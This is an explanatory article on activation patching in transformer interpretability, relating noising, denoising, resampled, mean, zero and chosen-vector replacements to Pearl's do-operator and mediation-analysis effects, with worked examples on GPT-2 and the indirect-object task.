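# Activation patching as a causal intervention: the do-operator and the choice between chosen vectors and resampled activations

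## Transformers, hidden states and the patching experiment

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs a trained network on an input, overwrites one of its intermediate vectors, lets the rest of the computation proceed from the altered vector, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the overwritten vector mattered on that input. Researchers apply the technique mostly to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Activation patching is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement.

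Experiments of this kind are unusually easy on a neural network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that an experimenter can rerun a language model on the same sentence under any intervention and compare the outputs directly. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, by contrast, never learns what another drug would have done to the same patient at the same moment.

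### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings a weighted mix of their information into the current position. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

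Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector they read. They add to it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write its update at position i and layer l as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the summed output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. Each h is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state at the final position into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

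```
"John"    "and"    "Mary"    ...    "to"
   |        |         |               |
        one embedding per token
   |        |         |               |    <- residual streams
first layer:     + attention heads (this and earlier positions)
                 + MLP             (this position only)
   |        |         |               |
        ... ten more layers ...
   |        |         |               |
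twelfth layer:   + attention heads, + MLP
                                      |
                                 unembedding
                                      |
                        one logit per vocabulary token
```

Two features of this design matter for patching. Information travels only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so overwriting the hidden state at "Mary" in some middle layer leaves all earlier layers and positions as they were, and can change only what later layers compute at "Mary" and after it. The other feature is additivity. Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, the logits too break up into a sum of contributions, one from each component plus one from the embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. (A normalisation step just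 before the unembedding makes this slightly inexact.)

### One prompt pair, three runs

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). An IOI prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops before the recipient, as in "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A model can solve the task by collecting the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. On 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter count, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank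 another word above both.

A patching experiment needs a second prompt that differs from the first in the respect under study. Take "John and Mary went out; Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". One token has changed and the length is the same, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. By convention the first prompt is the clean one and the second the corrupted one, though nothing is wrong with the second as English. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this very swap. The experiment then takes three runs:

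1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the experimenter stores its activations. "Mary" outscores "John".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the experimenter records the output. "John" outscores "Mary".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches one selected location, say the output of head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) at the last token, the experimenter discards the value just computed and writes in the stored clean one. The later layers recompute from there.

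If "Mary" becomes more likely relative to "John" between the second run and the third, that head's output carried information about the difference between the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats the third run for every location of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair.

Zhang and Nanda ran such a sweep over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit of 26 heads for the task, including "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads, which keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. All the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected belonged to this circuit, but with their preferred settings they found only one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition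 heads. A single sweep is therefore better for finding heads to investigate than for identifying a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues had found the heads that this sweep missed by closely inspecting attention patterns and using path patching, a finer variant in which the altered value reaches only selected downstream components.

The third run above writes a clean value into the corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests which locations restore the original answer. Noising writes corrupted-run values into the clean run to test which locations break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric and can give different results for the same component.

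The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that if the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that represent the language. In the John and Mary pair, both names appear in the same order in the opening clause, so the experiment traces who the recipient is. Patching does not detect processing that is the same for both prompts. For example, a head that raises the score of names in general does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing.

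### Scoring a patch

The commonest yardstick for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the competing one:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The ratio of the two names' probabilities is e raised to the power of the logit difference, LD. Wang and colleagues measured an average LD of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and on a single prompt that value would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both names' logits equally leaves LD unchanged. Because components add to the logits, a component's measured effect on LD also tends to stay the same regardless of what the rest of the model is doing. Its effect on a probability depends more on the starting point, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

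To compare patches across prompts, researchers rescale the result so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Run | "Mary" logit | "John" logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 13.6 | 16.6 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted, one head restored | 14.8 | 15.2 | −0.4 |

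The recovery is (−0.4 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 2.6 / 6.5 = 0.4, so restoring one head has closed 40% of the gap. "John" still has the higher logit, so a measure that only checked which name ranked higher would have recorded no effect. Suppose that noising the same head lowers the clean run's logit difference from 3.5 to 2.2. On the same scale, the patched run scores 5.2 / 6.5 = 0.8, so the patch has removed 20% of the gap, which need not match the 40% closed by restoring the head.

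Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and restoring the clean output of such a head would probably give a score below zero. Positive scores can also mislead. The model gives "John" a high score in a corrupted run, so a patch that simply damages the model and flattens its output will lower "John" and look like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. The head in the table above passes that check because "Mary" rises by 1.2 and "John" falls by 1.4.

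The same fraction can be computed from measures other than the logit difference. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the right answer and multiplies the fraction by 100.

### Three origins and a tangle of names

The method grew out of three lines of work, each with its own vocabulary. Vig and colleagues took theirs from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They used it to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To see which neurons carried this change, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set chosen neurons to the values they take when the word is "man". They intervened on attention heads in a similar way,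 overwriting attention weights on sentences that differ in a pronoun. The effects were concentrated, and in GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether BERT, an earlier Google transformer, had learned that negation reverses entailment ("dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance"). They first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a hidden state. The probes recovered the relation between the two words at nearly all of the 36 locations tested, so the results did not show which locations the model used. The researchers then swapped hidden states between inputs, an operation they named the interchange intervention, and checked whether the output flipped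 exactly when the hypothesised algorithm implied it should. They made about seven million swaps at one location, then searched for sets of examples on which every swap behaved as predicted. The largest set they found contained 98 of the 2,678 examples, which is far more than expected by chance but only a small part of the dataset. Larger sets may exist, because the greedy search did not try every combination.

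Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of the swap in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. If some location stores the sum of the first two, copying its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They applied the same reasoning to sentences with several quantifiers and concluded that a BERT model had partly reproduced the tree-shaped logic behind the task, while a weaker baseline network had not.

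Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored one clean hidden state at a time. On average across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state, in layer 15 at the subject's last token, raised it by 8.7 points. They attributed most of this recovery to MLPs in the middle layers. Zhang and Nanda later found a much weaker peak in those layers when they replaced the subject with another name instead of adding noise.

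Today these names overlap almost completely. Zhang and Nanda treat causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda use the terms in much the same way, but recommend dropping "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the version with random noise and others use it for denoising in general.

Authors also define "activation patching" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda focus on replacing an activation with one saved from a run on a different input, though they allow that writing in zeros or an average can count as patching too. Ferrando and colleagues allow any replacement value and express the overwrite with the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) include mediation analysis and path patching under activation patching,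 but treat ablation (removing a component's contribution) and steering (adding a chosen direction to hidden states) separately. The broad definition is more convenient for comparing replacement values, because the narrow one excludes vectors that the experimenter has made up.

The word "clean" is used in two senses. A clean run is a run on the unaltered prompt, and a clean activation is one saved from that run. "Clean injection" means writing or adding a vector that the experimenter has chosen rather than copied from another run. Here "clean" describes the inserted vector, not the prompt. Denoising is therefore not clean injection, even though it inserts clean activations. "Clean injection" is not a settled term in the literature, and "chosen-vector insertion" is less likely to cause confusion.

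Suppose a sweep has singled out one attention head at the last token of the John and Mary prompt. The experimenter must still choose what to write in place of that head's output. It could be the head's output from the corrupted prompt, its average output over several hundred prompts, a vector of zeros, or a vector designed to push the model towards "Mary". The code is nearly the same for each option, and every option yields a score.

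## What the do-operator says about a patched hidden state

All of these options are the same operation with different values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the do-operator for operations like this, which set a variable from outside and let the rest of the system respond. The operator acts on a structural causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and a trained network already has this form.

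### The network as a structural causal model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define a structural causal model as

M = ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩

U contains the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and V contains the endogenous variables, which the model computes. F contains a function, or structural equation, for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from those of its parents, the variables that directly determine it. P(u) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Once the exogenous variables have values, the equations determine the values of the endogenous variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its children.

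| Part of the causal model | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Exogenous variables U | The prompt |
| Endogenous variables V | Hidden states, outputs of heads and MLPs, logits |
| Structural equations F | The computations in each layer, with the trained weights |
| Distribution P(u) | The source of the prompts, such as the IOI templates |

The residual update is one of the structural equations, and no arrow in the graph runs from a later token position to an earlier one.

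Researchers still have to decide what counts as one variable. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers and acknowledged that this is probably too coarse. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a study of Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treated each attention head at each token position as a separate variable. In their graph, every head has an arrow to all later components through the residual stream. Both graphs describe transformers correctly, but they have different variables to intervene on.

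### Deleting one equation

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small network with two hidden layers as its running example. Here are the network's equations in an ordinary run and under an intervention on the first hidden layer.

```
ordinary run          under do(H1 = h)

X  = the input        X  = the input
H1 = f1(X)            H1 = h              <- replaced
H2 = f2(H1)           H2 = f2(H1)
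Y  = f3(H2)           Y  = f3(H2)
```

The intervention do(H1 = h) replaces the equation for H1 with the constant h and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into H1 but keeps the arrows out of it. A patched run computes H2 and Y by solving the new equations from top to bottom.

Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input and intervention always give the same result. If h is the value that H1 would have had anyway, the output does not change, which gives a quick test of patching code. Geiger and colleagues add that when interventions set variables to constants, interventions on different variables give the same result in any order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

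Ferrando and colleagues write the output of a patched run as

f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃))

where x is the prompt, f^c(x) is the output of component c on that prompt, and h̃ is the replacement. They define the effect of the patch as

A(c) = diff( f(x), f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃)) )

The function diff can be a difference in logits or probabilities, or the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If diff is subtraction, the head whose noising lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.2 has an effect of 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a harmful patch gets a negative score. Either way, the later layers recompute after the patch, so the score combines direct and indirect effects.

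### Setting a state and observing it

The vertical bar in Ferrando and colleagues' notation marks an intervention, not conditioning as in a conditional probability. To compute the effect of do(H = h), a researcher overwrites H with h on every prompt. To condition on H = h, the researcher would instead run many prompts and look only at the outputs of those on which H came out as h.

A made-up network shows how much the two can differ. Let x be 1 for French prompts and 0 for English ones, and let half the prompts be French. Two components, m and b, detect the language, so m = x and b = x. The output is y = b, and nothing uses m.

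- Among prompts with m = 1, the output is always 1, because all of them are French. So P(y = 1 | m = 1) = 1.
- Writing m = 1 on every prompt changes no output, because b still follows the language. So P(y = 1 | do(m = 1)) = 0.5.

The variable m perfectly predicts the output because both depend on the language of the prompt, but the network does not use m to produce the output. Observing m = 1 tells us that the prompt is French, whereas setting m = 1 does not change the mix of prompts. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) makes the general point that, in a structural causal model, replacing one variable's equation does not alter the distributions of the variables upstream of it.

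Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to interpretability research in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that observing activations establishes associations between components and behaviour, while ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes a measured behaviour over a set of prompts. The probes on BERT, for example, established only an association, like the one between m and y in the toy network.

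Conditioning and intervening also differ on values that never occur. No prompt gives m = 5 in the toy network, so conditioning has no prompts to select and P(y | m = 5) is undefined. The intervention do(m = 5) is still well defined, because the experimenter can set m to 5 and run the rest of the network.

### Running the intervention instead of inferring it

Much of the theory of causation deals with interventions that nobody can carry out. Epidemiologists cannot assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they have to work out the effect of smoking from records of people who chose to smoke. They must assume a causal graph and then prove that, given the graph, the records determine the effect. Statisticians call the second step identification. It can fail if an unmeasured factor, such as a genetic trait, influences both smoking and disease.

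Patching skips this step because the experimenter has the graph and can run the intervention. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers know a network's causal model "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameters. Researchers can also run long chains of interventions quickly and read every variable at once. In the French and English example, the common cause would make it hard to tell from recordings of m and y alone whether m affects y, but overwriting m once would show this directly.

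Running the network also lets an experimenter set a hidden state to a value it could never take without the intervention. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) estimates effects from observational data, and its method cannot handle such interventions. A network returns logits for any vector of the right length, and chosen-vector insertion depends on this.

An average effect over 500 prompts is an estimate for the larger population of prompts, and it could be wrong for prompts of another kind. Interpreting the effect is harder, because the variables that researchers can set precisely have no obvious meaning. Geiger and colleagues say that in one sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and equations account for everything it does. A correct value of f(x | do(H = h)) is one more low-level fact, and researchers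 still lack an account that a person can understand.

### Fixed, stochastic and soft interventions

The intervention described so far replaces an equation with a constant. Two other kinds of replacement are common in work on language models.

| Intervention | New rule for H | Does H still depend on the prompt? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-value | H = h | No | Writing a stored activation, a mean, zeros or a chosen vector |
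| Stochastic | H drawn at random from a distribution p | No | Resampling from a reference distribution |
| Soft | H = f(parents) + αv | Yes | Steering |

Authors use these names differently, so the new rule for H identifies an intervention more reliably than its label does. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) calls a fixed-value intervention "atomic" and treats it as the special case of a stochastic intervention that gives one value all the probability. Geiger and colleagues use "atomic" for any intervention on a single variable, and *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* calls a random draw "soft".

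In a stochastic intervention, every single run is still a fixed-value one, and chance enters only in the choice of h. With replacement prompts x̃ from a reference distribution, the expected output is the average

E[ f(x | do(f^c(x) = f^c(x̃))) ]

over draws of x̃. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On average the replacements removed almost all of the overwritten layer's own contribution to the score of the model's top token, but results varied considerably from one replacement to the next. One resampled patch is therefore a noisy estimate of the stochastic intervention. A mean patch involves no such noise. It uses many prompts to compute h, but then writes the same h every time, so it belongs with the fixed values.

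Steering keeps the old equation and adds to it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the operation as

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. In the general literature on causal models, *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) gives adding a constant as a simple example of a soft intervention. Its biological counterpart is a gene knockdown, which reduces a gene's expression without setting it to zero.

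On a single prompt, soft and fixed interventions are equivalent. The natural state h(x) is one particular vector, so adding αv produces the same run as do(H = h(x) + αv). Across several prompts, the two differ. Suppose a one-dimensional state is 1 on some prompts and −1 on others. Adding 4 gives 5 and 3, so later layers still receive different values for the two groups, whereas setting the state to 5 on every prompt removes that difference.

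Setting a value and adding to it also differ when repeated. Setting a value to 5 twice leaves it at 5, while adding 4 twice adds 8. This matters when steering at two layers, because the state at the second layer already includes the effects of steering at the first. To reproduce the run by setting fixed values, the experimenter would have to take the second value from the steered run, not the ordinary one.

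### Where the overwrite happens

In the small network with two hidden layers, overwriting H1 cuts the input off from the output, because every path from X to Y goes through H1. In a transformer, an attention head's output is only one term in the residual sum, so when the experimenter replaces it, the other terms still come from the current prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the routes around a patched component its bypass. For an attention head, the bypass includes the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive the replaced term mixed with the original ones, and because these layers are nonlinear, the effect of the replacement can depend on what the bypass is carrying.

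At the other extreme, an experimenter can overwrite the whole residual state at the last token position after the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding are still to come, so

f(x | do(h(last position, last layer) = h̃)) = unembed(normalise(h̃))

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side. If h̃ comes from the clean run of the John and Mary experiment, the patched run reproduces the clean logits exactly and the recovery score is 1. The same would hold for any pair of prompts and any behaviour. This result follows from the graph alone, so it does not show where the model computed the answer.

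Overwriting the last layer's state at the word "Mary" just as predictably has no effect on the next token, because no later layer can carry the change to the final position. The outcome is less certain halfway up the network. Overwriting the residual state at the last position in layer 6 discards all the information accumulated there, but attention heads in later layers can still copy information from earlier words. A score of 1 there would be informative because it would mean that the later layers added nothing from the corrupted prompt that changed the answer. Researchers therefore have to consider the patch's position in the graph when they interpret a score.

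### Five replacement values in one equation

Even with the component and the site settled, the choice of value can change the result completely. Consider a network whose last step is

y = ReLU(m + b − 1)

where ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable m is the output of the component under test, and b stands for the bypass. Keep b at 1, so that y = ReLU(m). On natural prompts m is −1 half of the time and 1 the other half. On the current prompt m = 1, and therefore y = 1.

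| Replacement | Value written for m | Resulting y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampled value | −1 or 1 | 0 or 1, average 0.5 | −0.5 on average |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Chosen value | 5 | 5 | +4 |

Resampling and the mean patch give different results even though both use the same two natural values, −1 and 1. Resampling applies ReLU to each value and then averages the results, which gives 0.5. The mean patch averages the values first and then applies ReLU, which gives 0. The zero patch also gives 0 here, but the two patches match only because the natural values average to zero. If m were naturally 1 or 3, the mean patch would give y = 2 and the zero patch would still give 0.

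Every row of the table is a valid use of the do-operator, and each value of y is what the output would be if m had the value in that row. But the rows suggest different descriptions of the component. It looks like a switch that turns the output on and off under resampling, but like an amplifier under the chosen value, which can drive y up to 5 even though y never exceeds 1 on a natural prompt with b = 1. Both descriptions are true of the equation, but only the switch describes what happens on natural prompts. The notation do(m = h) does not distinguish values the network regularly produces from values it never produces.

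Unnatural values can still be useful, because natural ones leave some questions open. We can compare ReLU(m) with two other equations the network might have contained.

| Value of m | ReLU(m) | ReLU(m), capped at 1 | (m + 1) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (natural) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (natural) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (mean or zero) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 (chosen) | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Patches with natural values cannot distinguish the three equations, but a single patch with m = 5 can. Predicting the effect of steering requires this information. It doesn't help explain the network's behaviour on ordinary prompts, where all three equations give identical outputs, and it can mislead if the large value activates a hidden pathway, a part of the later computation that is idle on natural prompts.

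Natural values do not guarantee the right explanation either, because later layers may compensate for the overwrite. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a variable x normally equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f. The term f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. In an ordinary run, x supplies the entire output. After do(x = 0), f supplies it instead, so y does not change and the measured effect of x is zero. Using resampled activations, they found a milder version of this self-repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When they overwrote attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for roughly 70% of the lost score. The small remaining effect is accurate for the overwritten network, but it understates what the layer contributes in an ordinary run.

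Geiger and colleagues consider a component whose output is the same for every possible input. Swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing. Adding a steering vector at the same place may still change the model's output dramatically if later layers are sensitive to that direction. Such a vector would give real control over the model, even though the component carries no information about the prompt.

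## Which causal effect a patch measures

In the John and Mary example, restoring one head in the corrupted run closed 40% of the gap in logit difference, while noising the same head in the clean run removed only 20% of it. Both patches apply the do-operator correctly and switch the head's activation between the same two values. The scores differ because the rest of the network processes a different prompt in each case. Causal mediation analysis has separate names for the two effects and for the difference between them.

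### Total, direct and indirect effects

In mediation analysis terms, the treatment in a patching experiment is the prompt, the mediator M (the intermediate variable) is the output of the patched component, and the outcome Y is a score such as the logit difference. Let a be the clean prompt and a' the corrupted one. Y(a, M(a')) is the score on the clean prompt when the experimenter sets the component's output to its value on the corrupted prompt. In do-operator notation, the run that produces this score is f(a | do(M = M(a'))).

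| Run | Notation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Y(a) | 3.5 |
| Clean, head noised | Y(a, M(a')) | 2.2 |
| Corrupted, head restored | Y(a', M(a)) | −0.4 |
| Corrupted | Y(a') | −3.0 |

The total effect of the prompt is Y(a) − Y(a') = 6.5. The indirect effect passes through the component, and the direct effect bypasses it. The two always add up to the total in a linear network, but they may not in a nonlinear one.

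*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains why indirect effects are harder to define than direct ones. An experimenter can measure a direct effect by holding the mediators constant, but in a nonlinear system, holding variables constant cannot isolate the indirect effect. Pearl's solution was to keep the treatment unchanged and give the mediator the value it would have had under the other treatment, which in a neural network can be obtained with one extra run.

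Some papers treat the component's output, rather than the prompt, as the cause. McGrath and colleagues call the whole effect of overwriting a layer its total effect. The layer's direct effect is the change in the logits when every later component keeps its original output, so that the altered value reaches the unembedding only through the residual stream. When the prompt is the cause, this "total effect" is an indirect effect, because it passes through the patched layer.

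### Two indirect effects and their difference

Denoising measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The difference between them is an interaction (INT):

```
PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')                            denoising
NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))                             noising
INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')
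NIE = PIE + INT
```

With the numbers above, PIE is 2.6, NIE is 1.3 and INT is −1.3. The head's effect is half as large when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt. A positive INT would mean that the clean context amplifies the head's effect. The pure direct effect is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 5.2, and adding PIE and INT to it gives the total effect, 2.6 + 5.2 − 1.3 = 6.5.

The names can be confusing because Pearl's "natural indirect effect" keeps the treatment at its baseline, so it is the quantity called PIE here. Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on the choice of baseline. If the experimenter swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising run becomes a denoising run, NIE becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed, and INT stays the same. NIE and PIE are therefore equally valid measures of the component's effect, each in a different context, and INT measures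 how much the effect differs between those contexts.

Interaction requires a bypass, a route from input to output that avoids the component. In the small network with two hidden layers, H1 had no bypass, so NIE and PIE would both equal the total effect, and INT would be 0. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every head and MLP, and the nonlinear layers above can make the effect of a patch depend on what the bypass carries.

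### AND circuits and OR circuits

Two small functions show how much NIE and PIE can differ. Let m be the component and b the bypass, both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one.

| Run | y = ReLU(m + b − 1) | y = min(m + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (m = 1, b = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, component noised (m = 0, b = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, component restored (m = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted (m = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
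| **NIE** | 1 | 0 |
| **PIE** | 0 | 1 |
| **INT** | 1 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising find different components. An AND gate needs both inputs, so noising either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. An OR gate needs just one input, so restoring either one repairs the output, but noising only one doesn't break it. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

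Their longer example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring its output recovers "Prize" even though the earlier components are still corrupted, while restoring only the head's output leaves the neuron without "Peace".

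*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the AND pattern, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from the interaction.

### Following a single route

An ordinary patch sends the altered value to every later component. It cannot distinguish a head that acts on the output through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head merely boosts or dampens its signal. Path patching can, because it sends the altered value along selected routes only. Wang and colleagues used it between pairs of components, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their running example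 is a residual network with two layers:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input occurs four times, once for each route to the output. They give every occurrence its own copy:

G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Changing x3 alone alters only what f1 receives from f0. Suppose that f0(x) = 2x, f1(z) = z², and the input changes from 1 to 0. The original output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x3 alone gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the route through f1 accounts for a drop of 8. Changing x1 alone gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, a drop of 2. An ordinary patch on f0 changes both copies and gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10.

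Outside neural networks, researchers often cannot estimate an effect along only selected routes. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the obstacle, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified in 2005. If the treatment affects a variable that feeds both a selected route and an excluded one, that variable, called a recanting witness, would have to take two values at once. The residual stream just below any component is a recanting witness, but researchers can give it both values by copying the network's computation.

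Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head raises the score of "athan". In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token. The researchers kept the routes in this account and fed unrelated text into all other routes through the two induction heads of a small two-layer model. On a scale where 0% is no better than treating the heads as irrelevant and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example, the standard account reached 28.2%. Adding more routes, including some for longer repeated patterns and for a general tendency to repeat earlier words, raised this to 73.5%.

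Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen routes are sufficient. If the output is the majority vote of many identical components, any set that contains a majority reproduces it, and the experiment does not reveal the other components.

### How large the interaction can be

Let δM be the change in the component's output when the prompt changes from a' to a, and δB the change in its bypass. For a smooth downstream function, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

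INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (greatest curvature)

The matrix H̄ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual states in the four runs. These derivatives describe how the downstream function curves. INT is zero if either the component or its bypass does not move. It is also zero, however far they move, if the downstream function is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over that parallelogram. For example, if y = m × b, the second derivative with respect to m and b is 1 everywhere, so INT equals the product of the two movements. If m rises by 2 and b by 3, INT is 6.

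In GPT-2 small, moving six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values made INT grow roughly in proportion to the distance, so the choice of prompts also matters. The table gives the rank correlation between NIE and PIE across all attention heads, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

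| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

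Vig and colleagues found NIE and PIE nearly equal for attention heads on sentences that differ in a single pronoun, as expected from the bound. But patching between closer prompts can miss relevant components. Both prompts in a swapped-name pair contain a repeated name, so a patch between them misses much of the mechanism that detects repetition. A ranking by noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26 for these pairs, whereas one of them ranks second when the names are unrelated.

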